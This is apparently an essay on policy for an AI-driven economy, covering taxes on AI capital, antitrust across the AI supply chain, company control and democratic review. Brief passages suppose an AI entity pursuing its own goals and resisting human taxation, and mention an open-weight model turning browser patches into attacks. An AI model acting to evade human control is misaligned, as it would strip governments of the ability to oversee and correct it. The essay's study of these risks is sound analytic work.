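They want to spare business use in the first stage because taxes on inputs push firms towards less efficient methods. Suppose AI can do a job for $95 and older software can do it for $100. A 10% token tax raises the price of the AI to $104.50, so the firm uses the older software. The government collects nothing and the economy wastes $5. Taxes on inputs also build up as each firm passes them on to the next. A token tax on consumers avoids both problems, and governments could collect it through the existing value-added tax system, which already refunds businesses for the tax on their inputs.

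The calculation changes if the $100 would have paid a worker, since keeping that person employed may save more than $5 in public support. Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz have argued that where redistribution is costly, taxes on labour-replacing machines can steer inventors towards tools that make workers more productive. Korinek and Lockwood accept this argument but add that it fails once labour has lost most of its value. A robot tax meant to steer invention would therefore have to come well before the stage at which Korinek and Lockwood would use one to raise money.

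By the second stage, a consumption tax no longer reaches enough of the economy, because an AI-run company that reinvests everything sells little to human consumers. Such a company may also report hardly any taxable profit, which leaves its chips, data centres and robots as the obvious things to tax.

### The harvesting problem

To work out how heavily to tax AI capital in the second stage, Korinek and Lockwood consider an extreme case in which one AI entity owns all capital. Each year goes as follows:

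1. The capital produces output in proportion to its size.
2. The AI entity spends part of its resources on its own goals, which the government can't tax and which don't benefit people.
3. The government takes a fixed share, τ, of what remains, and people live on it.
4. The AI entity reinvests the rest.

The government faces the same choice as a forester, who can cut more timber now or leave more trees to grow. Korinek and Lockwood assume that a 1% rise in consumption is worth the same to people however rich they are, and that people value a benefit next year at β times the same benefit this year. The part of total human welfare that depends on the tax rate is then

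ln τ / (1 − β) + β ln(1 − τ) / (1 − β)²

The first term is the benefit of taking a larger share every year. The second is the cost of slower growth, which is larger because it accumulates. Welfare is highest when (1 − β)/τ = β/(1 − τ), which simplifies to

**τ = 1 − β**

So the best tax rate on AI capital equals the human discount rate, which is how much less people value a benefit for each year they have to wait for it. Economists commonly put the discount rate at about 4%.

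If AI capital of 100 earns 10% a year, a 4% tax on it yields 4 and the capital still grows by 6%. (In the model the tax comes after the year's growth, so it takes 4% of 110, which is 4.4, and leaves 105.6.) With the model's timing, three different tax rates give people these amounts to live on:

| Tax rate | First year | 30 years later | 60 years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.2 | 21 | 199 |
| 4% | 4.4 | 23 | 116 |
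| 8% | 8.8 | 13 | 18 |

A more patient society would choose the lower rate. AI's productivity and goals don't affect the answer, but this follows from the assumption about how people value consumption. If people are less willing to put off consumption than this assumes, faster growth justifies a higher tax, because future people will be much richer. In Korinek and Lockwood's example, capital grows by 20% a year before tax and the best rate is about 11%. With 10% growth, the same formula gives about 7%. The 4% figure is therefore an illustration and would be a poor target for legislation.

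Taxing the returns on AI capital and distributing the revenue also leaves control with the capital's owners. If the owners start with 1% of all wealth and their assets grow ten percentage points a year faster than everyone else's, they will hold half of all wealth in about 46 years. A tax that takes four of those points would only delay this to about 77 years. To stop the owners' share from rising, the tax would have to take all ten points, or the people who receive the revenue would have to invest much of it.

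### If AI capital can leave or resist

The model assumes that the AI entity stays in the country and pays. In practice, a government can't for long tax owners more than they would lose by avoiding the tax. If moving abroad costs them the equivalent of 1% of their capital a year, an annual 4% tax on that capital will drive them out and raise nothing, while a tax just under 1% would raise almost 1% of their capital each year.

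Trammell and Patel expect that owners will find it easier to escape taxes on capital. They can build their next data centre abroad instead of moving an existing one. If two countries have equal amounts of capital earning 5%, and investors put all new capital into the one with lower taxes, that country will have twice as much as the other after about eight years. If capital earns 100%, this will happen within one year. AI chips also wear out or become obsolete quickly, and a factory without workers can operate almost anywhere, perhaps in international waters or space.

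The economist Matthew Weinzierl (2025) raises a more basic problem in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, a comment that the National Bureau of Economic Research published on an earlier draft of the framework. He asks why AI systems that were in charge would let people tax them at all. If people are still in charge, he finds capital taxes much less radical than Korinek and Lockwood do. Most countries already tax dividends, capital gains and company profits, and in a very rich economy slightly slower investment would matter little. He thinks these taxes also make the economic system seem legitimate, a benefit that standard tax theory ignores and that may outweigh the lost efficiency.

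Weinzierl is more worried about people who lose their careers, and would use some of the revenue to subsidise work instead of relying on a universal basic income. His question about control is a harder problem for the framework, because the second stage needs a government that can still enforce taxes on the most powerful entity in the economy, and the model doesn't explain how the government would keep that ability.

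### Whether to tax capital early

Trammell and Patel want a global, highly progressive tax on capital, because only redistributing capital would keep both income and control widely spread. They admit that the tax would slow growth, and by more than it would today, since saving would drive growth once machines could build machines. They would tax large inheritances especially heavily and subsidise small ones. An inheritance tax should discourage saving less than other taxes on capital, because people seem to care less about what their heirs receive than about what they will spend themselves, and about half of what they leave is money they didn't live long enough to use. But it collects from each fortune only about once a generation, which is far too slow for a fast AI transition.

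Korinek and Lockwood, by contrast, advise governments to avoid taxing AI capital in the short term. They compare a compute tax to taxing steel during the industrial revolution. (Korinek has an unpaid position on an advisory council at Anthropic, which had no input into their analysis.)

Albrecht gives the best reason for their caution. If savers insist on a certain return after tax, a tax on capital makes them save less until the return before tax rises enough to compensate them. Workers then have fewer machines to work with, so their wages fall. The table shows the long-run effect in a standard model in which owners of capital receive 40% of output, capital loses 6% of its value each year and savers insist on a 4% return after tax.

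| | No tax | 20% tax on the return |
|---|---|---|
| Return before tax | 4% | 5% |
| Capital | 400 | 341 |
| Output | 100 | 94 |
| Wages | 60 | 56.3 |
| Tax revenue | 0 | 3.4 |

Workers lose 3.7 in wages, so they would be worse off even if the government gave them all of the revenue. Albrecht adds that a global agreement wouldn't solve this, because it would stop owners from moving their capital abroad but not from spending it instead of saving it. The easier it is for machines to replace workers, the more the capital stock shrinks.

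This argument is weaker if AI owners, unlike ordinary savers, have more money than they can spend, because they may keep investing even at a lower return. A tax on any rents that AI firms earn doesn't reduce investment at all. After full automation, few wages would be left to protect. Albrecht therefore has the better case for most of the transition, and Trammell and Patel have the better case for the end of it, when owners would be best able to resist the tax.

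Governments could still start by ending subsidies for capital. Korinek and Lockwood note that American companies can often deduct an investment from their taxable income faster than it loses value, and can also deduct the interest on their loans. The effective tax on a debt-financed investment can then be negative. Ending these subsidies would make some data centres more expensive, but it would only raise the tax on their normal return to zero.

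### Whether taxes can wait

A legislature can change a tax rate in its yearly budget, but a tax on capital also needs a register of who owns what, rules for valuing private companies and agreements with other countries. If a private AI company doubles in value in a year and the tax office uses last year's figure, a 4% tax collects only 2% of the company's current value. If the company pays no dividends, its owners may also lack the cash to pay the tax, so the government would have to accept shares or wait until the owners sell.

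The global minimum tax on companies was an easier agreement to reach, and it still took a long time. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, led the negotiations to stop governments from undercutting one another's tax rates. Large multinationals must pay at least 15% tax on their profits in every country where they operate. If a company pays only 5% on €100 million of profit in one country, governments can collect a top-up of roughly €10 million. The country where it made the profit may collect the top-up first, then the company's home country, then other countries where it operates. This gives low-tax countries a reason to charge 15% themselves, because otherwise another government may collect the money.

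Negotiators first put forward this plan for a global minimum corporate tax in 2020 (International Bar Association, *Unpicking Pillar Two*). On 1 July 2021, 130 countries backed a rate of at least 15%, but Ireland and Hungary did not (Euronews, *130 countries agree on minimum global corporate tax rate*, 2021). A final deal followed that October. The European Union adopted its directive in late 2022, Britain legislated in 2023, and the tax first applied in 2024. Companies had their first global filing season only in 2026 (Bramwell, *Analysis of the First Global Pillar Two Filing Season*, 2026). By October 2026, Indonesia's tax office had identified 22,662 taxpayers who seemed to be covered, but only 25% of them had complied (CNN Indonesia, *DJP Catat 22 Ribu Wajib Pajak Masuk Cakupan Pajak Minimum Global*, 2026).

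The global minimum corporate tax raised an estimated €79 billion to €109 billion in 2024, or 2.4% to 3.4% of all corporate tax, according to OECD figures reported by the Chinese financial site 中财网 in *全球最低税首年增收超千亿美元 未影响就业与投资* (2026). The OECD compared companies just above and just below the tax's size threshold and found no clear harm to jobs or investment. This is good evidence that countries acting together can tax mobile profits without driving investment away, though only at a low rate and over a short period. Ireland, which at first refused to join, now expects the tax to raise €5 billion next year and €3 billion a year in the longer term, according to The Irish Times' *OECD ‘top-up’ corporate tax to deliver €5bn boost to exchequer next year* (2026).

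But the United States has obtained an exemption from much of the global minimum tax. President Trump withdrew from the agreement in January 2025, and leading Republicans threatened to retaliate against foreign companies. The other countries conceded the exemption on 5 January 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Countries Carve Out US Business From Global Minimum Tax* (2026) explains that American companies no longer owe other countries top-up tax on profits made outside those countries, although a country can still charge it on profits they make within its borders. So far, only American companies qualify. Milin and Georges, in *The OECD's "Side-by-Side" System Preserves, But Weakens, the Global Minimum Tax*, consider this arrangement flawed but better than losing the tax altogether.

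The exemption is a bad sign for a global tax on AI capital, because the same country is home to most of the leading AI companies. A capital tax would also be harder to agree on than the minimum tax, which relies on profits that companies already report. Even if negotiations began now and moved as fast as those for the minimum tax, the first tax returns would come in about 2032. That would be years too late if Lifland and colleagues are right about how fast AI will advance, but early enough if the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel is right.

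Delay also makes the tax harder to pass, as it does for a levy paid in shares. As companies grow, their owners would owe more tax and have more resources to oppose it.

### Verdict on the criteria

| Criterion | Consumption tax with equal payments | Tax on rents | Yearly tax on large holdings of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leverage | Low for ownership, high for living standards | Moderate, depending on how much AI profit is rent | High if it matches the owners' lead in growth, low at 1% or 2% |
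| Time-sensitivity | Low where a value-added tax exists, moderate in the United States | Moderate, because officials need practice in measuring rents | High for registers, valuation and treaties, lower for the rate |
| Resistance to evasion | Moderate to high | Low to moderate, because firms can relabel profits | Low without shared ownership records |
| Need for international agreement | Low | Low for land, high for company profits | Very high |
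| Cost if the fear proves wrong | Low | Low if officials measure rents well | Moderate to high, from lower investment and wages |
| Risk of moving power to another holder | Moderate, because people depend on state payments | Moderate | Moderate, lower if the money goes into citizens' own accounts |

Governments can mostly leave consumption taxes and high rates on capital until later, but they need to set up the system for taxing capital now. They could do this by charging a tiny tax, such as 0.1% a year on wealth above $1 billion. Someone with $10 billion would pay $9 million, which is too little to affect investment much or to make moving abroad worthwhile. The tax office would have to find out who owns what, and courts would have to settle how to value private companies. US courts would also have to decide whether the Constitution allows a yearly federal tax on wealth, a question the Supreme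 Court left open in 2024. Owners would probably fight even a tax this small, because a later legislature could raise the rate in a single budget.

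## Competition law, company control and access to chips and models

Competition law can prevent a company from earning monopoly profits for long by keeping enough rivals in business, whereas a tax on economic rents takes part of those profits after a monopoly exists. How much competition law could achieve in a fast AI transition depends on which parts of the AI industry lack rivals, and on whether today's leaders could stay ahead without breaking the law.

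### Four layers of the industry

Chip makers sell to the owners of data centres, who rent computing power to model developers, whose models then run inside applications.

| Layer | How concentrated it is | What could make a lead last |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Very. Only the Dutch firm ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, Taiwan's TSMC manufactures most of those chips, and Nvidia leads in designing them for AI | Decades of know-how, very expensive factories, software written for Nvidia's chips |
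| Data centres | Fairly. Amazon, Microsoft and Google had a little over 60% of the world cloud market in late 2025 | Cheap capital, grid connections, long contracts |
| Frontier models | Fairly. About four American developers compete for the lead | Compute, and unreleased models that speed up research |
| Applications | Not very, although OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026 | Habit, and default placement on phones and in office software |

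Judging by profits, market power appears greatest at the top of this chain. In the quarter it reported in November 2026, Nvidia earned $65.3 billion on revenue of $115.8 billion, a margin of 56%, according to the news agency Xinhua. Anthropic's adjusted operating margin in the third quarter was 11%, on revenue of $16.8 billion, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The gap is very large, although these are different measures of profit and Anthropic is spending heavily to grow.

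Compute is also the input a newcomer would struggle most to obtain. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) puts Anthropic's contractual commitments at roughly $900 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. About $70.7 billion of that falls due in the twelve months after September 2026, slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate. Anthropic's October filing had already disclosed $417 billion in future leases (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026, *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*). Long contracts like these can keep rivals out even if nobody intends them to, because capacity one developer has reserved isn't available to another.

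Companies in different layers also own parts of one another. When Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026, seven technology companies bought another $26 billion of non-voting stock: Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and an arm of TSMC. Zinner reports that five of the seven already sold Anthropic chips or computing capacity, and that Amazon and Google ended up with 14.6% and 13.4% of the company. Several of these investors also back OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft had gained a 27% stake in OpenAI. Amazon and Nvidia joined a $110 billion funding round for the company in February 2026.

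Owning shares in a competitor weakens a company's incentive to compete with it. For every $100 of profit that Google takes from Anthropic with its own models, it loses about $13 through its Anthropic shares. That is too little to stop Google from competing, but a 50% stake would make many price cuts pointless.

### Whether model-making tends to monopoly

A natural monopoly is a market that one company can serve more cheaply than two. If C is the cost of producing a quantity Q, and two companies would otherwise produce Q₁ and Q₂, then

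C(Q₁ + Q₂) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂)

Railways are the standard example of a natural monopoly, because a second line between two towns is very expensive to build and carries the same passengers. In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, Vipra and Korinek (2023) expected the market for the most capable AI models to tend toward natural monopoly too, since training a model is expensive and answering one more question is cheap. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, by the legal scholars Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), likewise argues that machine learning has natural-monopoly features. Narechania also describes a feedback loop in which a popular model collects more data from its users, improves, and attracts more users.

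Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib reject this account in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (2026). They argue that whether training costs limit competition depends on the size of the market. By their figures, a $1 billion training run with perhaps $5 billion of running costs brings in more than $10 billion of revenue, which leaves room for several companies.

Their main argument is that developers behind the leader can stay close to it. They cite a 2020 scaling law from Jared Kaplan and colleagues, in which a model's prediction error is roughly proportional to compute raised to the power of −0.05. A developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would then have an error only about 12% higher. Training methods also improve, so the cost of reaching a given level of performance halves about every eight months. OpenAI spent over $100 million training GPT-4, and less than two years later the Chinese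 developer DeepSeek beat it with a model whose training run cost just over $5 million, not counting the research behind it.

Goldstein and Salib also doubt the feedback loop. Developers now improve models mostly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and training strengthens whatever worked. This depends more on good problems than on a large number of users. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) instead suggests that closed developers could pull ahead by training directly on live feedback from their users.

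If Goldstein and Salib are right, AI companies could become huge without becoming very profitable. In their scenario, the world economy grows by 10% a year to $672 trillion in 2045, and four AI companies each take in $10 trillion a year. Competition holds their margins to 1%, about what a grocery shop makes, so each earns $100 billion, a smaller share of world output than Google's profit is today. Customers get nearly all the gains. But Goldstein and Salib accept that a monopolist elsewhere in the supply chain could capture those gains, and that chips and cloud computing look substantially more concentrated than models.

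### How far followers are behind

Most followers release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Estimates of their lag vary with the test.

| Comparison | Lag behind the best closed models |
|---|---|
| Best open-weight model, December 2026 (Raschka) | 93 days |
| Best American open-weight model, December 2026 (Raschka) | 177 days |
| General ability, average since January 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4 months |
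| Cybersecurity, October 2026 (Epoch AI) | 6 to 7 months |
| Public benchmarks (*How far behind are open models?*) | 4 to 6 months |
| Private benchmarks (*How far behind are open models?*) | 8 to 10 months |

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured each open-weight model's lag by finding when a public closed model had first matched its score. The leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out in November. Earlier releases were mostly two to six months behind at launch, with no clear trend. Epoch AI, a research group, uses a different index and gets a similar average. In *How far behind are open models?*, the lag roughly doubled on private tests, probably because developers can't tune a model to questions they haven't seen.

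Kimi's price also supports Goldstein and Salib's argument. Kimi K3.1 Pro cost half as much as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, the only model ahead of it on one widely used index (Willison 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). A company with a secure monopoly wouldn't face an alternative that good at half the price.

This is convincing evidence that the market for AI models is competitive today, but it is weaker evidence about power during a fast transition, for three reasons.

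The same lag in months represents a larger gap in capability when progress is faster. If progress doubles in speed, a three-month lag equals six months of progress at the old pace. This is a practical concern because METR found that Anthropic's models are probably improving about twice as fast as before.

The lag also counts only models that the public can use. Raschka warns that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private ones. If a developer kept its strongest model in-house, its real lead could grow without changing these figures, and rivals couldn't learn from that model's answers. It might do this if using the model for research was worth more than selling access to it. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's core business plan as "closing the loop", meaning using its AI to improve its AI, and says the company expects to lose to rivals if it fails at this. Suppose a leader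 starts three months ahead and, with this kind of help, works twice as fast as a follower without it. After a year, the leader would be 15 months ahead, measured by the follower's pace.

Finally, running an open model still requires chips. Anyone may download Amazon's Ergo, but it has about 1.1 trillion parameters (the numbers that make up a model), so storing them at one byte each takes over a terabyte of fast memory. Vincent and colleagues warn that profiting from open models may depend on access to capital.

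Goldstein and Salib advise doing nothing for now about monopoly in AI models, because companies need some hope of high profits to invest in innovation. Barnett (2026) also sees little basis yet for antitrust action in generative AI, and the International Center for Law & Economics' *The Great AI Monopoly That Wasn't* argues that predictions of monopoly go beyond the evidence. They are probably right to oppose price controls on models. But their argument is about prices and innovation, and a company could offer customers excellent value while gaining far more power than anyone else.

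### Tools at each layer

Merger review lets an authority block an acquisition before it closes. It can apply to deals within any layer or between layers. Companies have learned to avoid it by hiring a company's staff and licensing its technology instead of buying the company. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of the AI start-up Inflection and paid about $650 million, largely to license its technology. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) decided that this counted as a merger but cleared it.

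A limit on cross-holdings could forbid a chip or cloud company from owning more than, say, 10% of a model developer, or from owning shares in two competing developers. The limit would have to count non-voting shares, because a supplier with contractual rights over a developer may not need votes to influence it. Zinner explains that Anthropic's suppliers have contractual rights over when it can draw on their financing and what happens if it doesn't pay its rent, although there is no sign that a supplier has used these rights to apply pressure.

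Separating the layers would go further by barring cloud companies from developing models. The LPE Project, a network of legal scholars, argues that a cloud company with its own models could favour them over its customers' models. But integration sometimes creates competition. Goldstein and Salib point out that Google's in-house chips now challenge Nvidia, so a strict separation could protect Nvidia from one of its strongest rivals in chips, the most concentrated layer.

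Access duties require a company to serve its competitors on fair terms without changing who owns it. *Monopolization in Generative AI Market* calls a version of this "compute neutrality" and treats nationalising the compute supply as a last resort. The European Union's Data Act already requires cloud providers to let customers switch, and bans switching charges from January 2027. Access duties work well when capacity is plentiful, but when chips are scarce, requiring equal treatment doesn't settle who gets them. An auction would favour the richest developer, and a quota would let officials decide.

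Governments can also build computing capacity and offer it to universities and small firms. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer, which opened fully in 2025, has 5,448 Nvidia chips and cost £225 million. That cost is less than half a percent of what Anthropic owes under its contracts over the next year. Public compute on this scale is useful for research, including independent safety testing, but it won't produce a rival to the leading developers. Goldstein and Salib doubt that even a much larger programme would, because private investors already fund new entrants generously.

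Vincent and colleagues propose organisations that would bargain over data, another input to AI. These organisations would negotiate how AI companies may use members' information, what the companies must report and what they must pay. Members would also have to stop companies from getting the same information by other routes. If reinforcement learning has made ordinary user data unimportant, most people would have little to bargain with. Scientists, programmers and other specialists who can write hard problems and check the answers would have more.

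### How long the cases take

| Case | Start | Result | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's purchase of Arm, a chip designer | September 2020 | Nvidia gave up in February 2022 after the US sued to block it | 17 months |
| US case against Google over search | October 2020 | A judge ordered remedies in September 2025, and both sides appealed | 59 months |
| US case against Meta over Instagram and WhatsApp | December 2020 | Meta won in November 2025 | 59 months |
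| British inquiries into cloud computing | October 2022 | The CMA recommended a further investigation in July 2025 | 33 months |
| British review of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI | December 2023 | The CMA found in March 2025 that Microsoft had influence but not enough control for a merger review | 15 months |
| EU case against Google over shopping results | November 2010 | Google lost its last appeal in September 2024 | Almost 14 years |

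The long American cases against Google and Meta suggest that late action can become unnecessary as well as difficult. The judge in the Google case refused to make the company sell its Chrome browser, partly because AI chatbots had begun to compete with search, but he banned exclusive contracts for Google's AI assistant, Gemini, and ordered the company to share some search data with rivals. Meta won largely because TikTok had become a strong competitor. New products had eroded both companies' positions during the litigation, much as new oil fields had eroded Standard Oil's.

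European authorities have tried to move faster. In November 2025 the European Commission opened investigations into Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud businesses under the Digital Markets Act, which lets it impose standing duties on very large platforms, and aimed to finish within a year. In December it opened a case over Meta's decision to keep rival AI assistants off WhatsApp. Two months later, it told Meta that it intended to order the company to give rivals access while the case continued. Such interim orders suit a fast transition best, although a company can suffer losses under one and then win the case.

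An American court case that began in December 2026 and took as long as those against Google and Meta would end in November 2031, about four years after the AI Futures Project expects a superhuman AI researcher.

### Who controls an AI company

Competition law affects how many companies lead, but a company's own rules determine who decides what it does. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed in October before selling shares, divides control between two groups:

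- The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects a majority of the board, currently four of seven directors.
- A company belonging to the seven co-founders holds a single share with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining three directors.

The founders' share pays nothing, and issuing new stock can't dilute it. If the founders can't agree how to vote, its votes are split in the same proportions as the public shareholders' votes. It lapses once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Each founder also owns about 240 million ordinary shares, and together the founders' shares make up roughly a tenth of the company. If they give away 80% of these, as they have pledged,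 they will own about 2% of Anthropic and still have more than half of the general vote.

The trust is supposed to put the public interest ahead of profit, but the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) points out in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that only existing trustees appoint new ones and that the trust agreement isn't public. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and expects the founders to run the company as long as enough of them stay.

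OpenAI says that its non-profit foundation controls the business, a role similar to that of Anthropic's trustees. The foundation also owns a large stake in the business, so unlike the trustees, it gains financially when the company grows. Public officials had more influence over this arrangement than over Anthropic's. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports that agreements with the attorneys general of Delaware and California gave the non-profit a veto over new model releases. Those officials had a say because OpenAI began as a charity, so they couldn't demand the same from most AI companies.

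Formal control can also fail when someone uses it. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. He returned four days later after a staff revolt and pressure from investors, and most of the directors who had removed him left (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). Staff had power over the board because OpenAI couldn't operate without them. The board of a company that ran mostly on AI could ignore such a revolt, which would remove one check on whoever controlled the board.

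Governments could require AI companies to publish documents such as the trust agreement, obtain approval before changing who elects the board, or let special founder shares expire after a fixed period. An expiry date would help ordinary people less than it seems to, because the votes would pass to other shareholders. Rich households own most public stock, and fund managers cast many of the votes. Investors also have little reason to demand an expiry date. Lichtenberg cites data showing that 41% of companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares, and that technology companies with multiple share classes have historically outperformed comparable stocks.

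These rules are easiest to impose before a company lists, while the terms are not yet settled. Anthropic has already listed. OpenAI may follow in 2027 (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*).

### Dispersal and safety

Having more developers leaves each with less power but makes it more likely that at least one will make a serious mistake. If each developer has an independent 2% chance of releasing something very dangerous in a given year, the chance that at least one does so that year is about 8% with four developers and 33% with twenty. Competition could also raise each developer's 2% risk by giving it a reason to shorten its safety tests.

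Open-weight models make the problem harder because a developer can't recall a model that people have already downloaded. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* described how one of them, GLM 5.3, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per attack. If open models lag six months behind the best closed models in cybersecurity, that is unfair, but it also gives defenders with access to the closed models time to find and repair weaknesses first.

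Concentration also creates safety risks. If most businesses use one model, a single flaw affects them all, and outsiders have no comparable model to check the developer's assurances against. A government might also find a lone developer harder to overrule than any of twenty smaller ones. A reasonable compromise would be to require fair access to powerful models through the developer's own servers, where it can detect misuse and withdraw access, and to allow open release once defenders have had time to prepare. Because the developer could still shut off access, this would spread the use of AI more than control over it.

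Competition law can also obstruct safety. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic won't slow down the most advanced development alone and wants any such commitment to cover the whole industry. But an agreement among rivals to hold back their products may be an illegal cartel. A legislature could exempt safety agreements that a regulator had approved and published. The legislature would have to watch for terms that burden newcomers more than leaders, since established companies would be most tempted to use the exemption that way.

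### Verdict on the criteria

| Criterion | Merger review and limits on cross-holdings | Access duties and separation of layers | Rules on company control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leverage | Moderate, because a company can still outgrow its rivals without buying them | Moderate to high while compute is scarce | Low for income, moderate for decisions |
| Time-sensitivity | High, because courts rarely undo a merger | Moderate, rising as long contracts take up capacity | High before a company lists, moderate afterwards |
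| Resistance to evasion | Low if only purchases count, moderate if licences and mass hiring count too | Low to moderate, because favouritism is hard to see | Moderate |
| Need for international agreement | Low, because any large market can obstruct a deal | Moderate for cloud services, high for chips | Low where the company is based |
| Cost if the fear proves wrong | Low | Moderate to high, from lost investment and integration | Low |
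| Risk of moving power to another holder | Low | Moderate, because officials may decide who gets compute | Moderate, because votes may pass to large investors |

Merger control deserves priority because blocking a deal is much easier than reversing one. Nvidia's attempt to buy Arm failed before the companies combined, so the authorities had nothing to separate. By contrast, the US Federal Trade Commission let Facebook, now Meta, buy Instagram in 2012 and sued to undo the purchase eight years later. To win, the FTC had to prove that Meta still held a monopoly, and in 2025 a judge ruled that it had failed to do so. Two merging AI developers could combine their staff, code and models within months, and a court couldn't easily separate what their teams had learned from each other.

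Competition authorities can block a deal only if they learn about it in time. Legislatures could require AI companies above a certain size to report large licensing deals, mass hiring from a competitor, non-voting stakes and long-term compute contracts before they take effect. This would cover the transactions that companies now use in place of mergers. Most of these transactions would go ahead after a short wait, and reporting them would be a small burden.

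## Democratic review when AI moves faster than legislatures

Rules on takeovers, taxes and AI-run companies will all contain mistakes that nobody notices until later. Democratic review requires that elected bodies or representative groups of citizens approve a decision, renew it or be able to revoke it. It does little to reduce concentration directly, but it preserves the power to change every other measure. Unlike human review of a single decision, which can correct one person's case, it can change the rule behind that decision.

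Suppose a new AI law has an even chance of being badly designed, and each later revision has an even chance of fixing it. Three revisions would cut the chance that the law is still bad from 50% to about 6%. If nobody can revise it, the chance stays at 50%, and the people who profit from the mistake have time to organise.

### Forms of review

| Form | How it works | What happens if nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
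| Prior approval | A legislature must vote before a project can start | The project doesn't start |
| Sunset clause | A law or permission ends on a set date unless the legislature renews it | It ends |
| Power of revocation | A legislature or minister may withdraw a permission at any time | It continues |
| Citizens' assembly | A group drawn by lottery studies a question and recommends an answer | Existing law stays, unless the legislature has to respond |
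| Referendum | All voters decide a question | Existing law stays |

Finland has required prior approval for nuclear reactors. A company first had to convince the government that its reactor would serve the overall good of society, and parliament then voted on the government's decision. The host town could also veto the plan. Parliament rejected a fifth reactor by 107 votes to 90 in 1993 and approved one by 107 to 92 in 2002. A similar vote could suit the few largest AI data centres, but not software that companies update every week.

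A sunset clause favours whoever gains if the legislature doesn't act. In 2001 the US Congress put an expiry date on several surveillance powers in the Patriot Act. In 2013 Edward Snowden revealed that the government was using one of them to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. That power was due to lapse in June 2015, so opponents didn't have to win a vote to end it, and Congress replaced it with a narrower one. But the 1994 ban on assault weapons also had an expiry date, and it lapsed in 2004 when Congress didn't renew it. In AI policy, expiry dates therefore make more sense for permissions given to companies than for protections against them.

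Renewal can also become a formality. Britain's Coronavirus Act of 2020 gave ministers emergency powers for up to two years and let the House of Commons end them at reviews every six months. At the first review, members debated for 90 minutes and voted 330 to 24 to keep the powers.

Powers of revocation are weaker still, because they have no effect unless someone uses them. The House of Commons can annul many regulations but last did so in 1979. In the United States, the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress can't cancel an executive decision by its own vote and has to pass a law, which the president can veto. A president who favoured an AI company could therefore protect its permission unless two thirds of each chamber voted to override the veto.

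### The EU's AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and gained the power to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose AI models in August 2026, more than five years later. AI's progress in mathematics shows how much the technology changed in that time. MATH, a test that Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published in March 2021, consists of school competition problems.

| Date | Stage of the AI Act | What AI could do in mathematics |
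|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the law | The best language models solved about 7% of the MATH problems |
| December 2023 | Parliament and member states agree on a text | GPT-4 solved about 42% of them |
| August 2024 | The law enters into force | Google DeepMind's systems had just solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad |
| August 2025 | Duties on general-purpose models begin | Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind had just solved five of that year's six |
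| August 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties | Less than four months later, a mathematician at Anthropic used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis |

The last entry comes from Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The problem is the Riemann hypothesis, which is about how prime numbers are distributed and had been open since 1859.

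The 2021 proposal for the EU's AI Act had no rules for general-purpose models, which few people outside research used at the time. Legislators added them during the negotiations, after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. The EU's procedure could accommodate this change only because ChatGPT came out before the final vote. The Commission can now fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026).

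Negotiations took about 32 months and formal approval another eight. The remaining 24 months were a waiting period that legislators chose so that companies and regulators could prepare. A legislature that needed to act faster could shorten the waiting period most easily, by applying a law immediately to the few companies with the staff to comply.

Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues see a similar delay in AI rules generally. They cite an MIT mapping project which found that regulators concentrate on systems already in use, when the important design choices are hard to undo. The US Congress has been slower than the EU. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

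Legislatures can act quickly when most members agree there is an emergency. The Coronavirus Act became law six days after ministers introduced it, and Norway's government drafted its "panic act" on waterfalls within days. Both laws were meant to be temporary, which made a hasty text easier to accept.

### Citizens' assemblies and deliberative polls

A lottery can produce a fairly representative group without an election. If 60% of the public hold a view, a majority of 99 randomly chosen people will hold it about 98% of the time. In practice the group is less representative, because many people decline the invitation. Members are hard to lobby in advance, since nobody knows who they will be, and they don't need donors for a re-election campaign.

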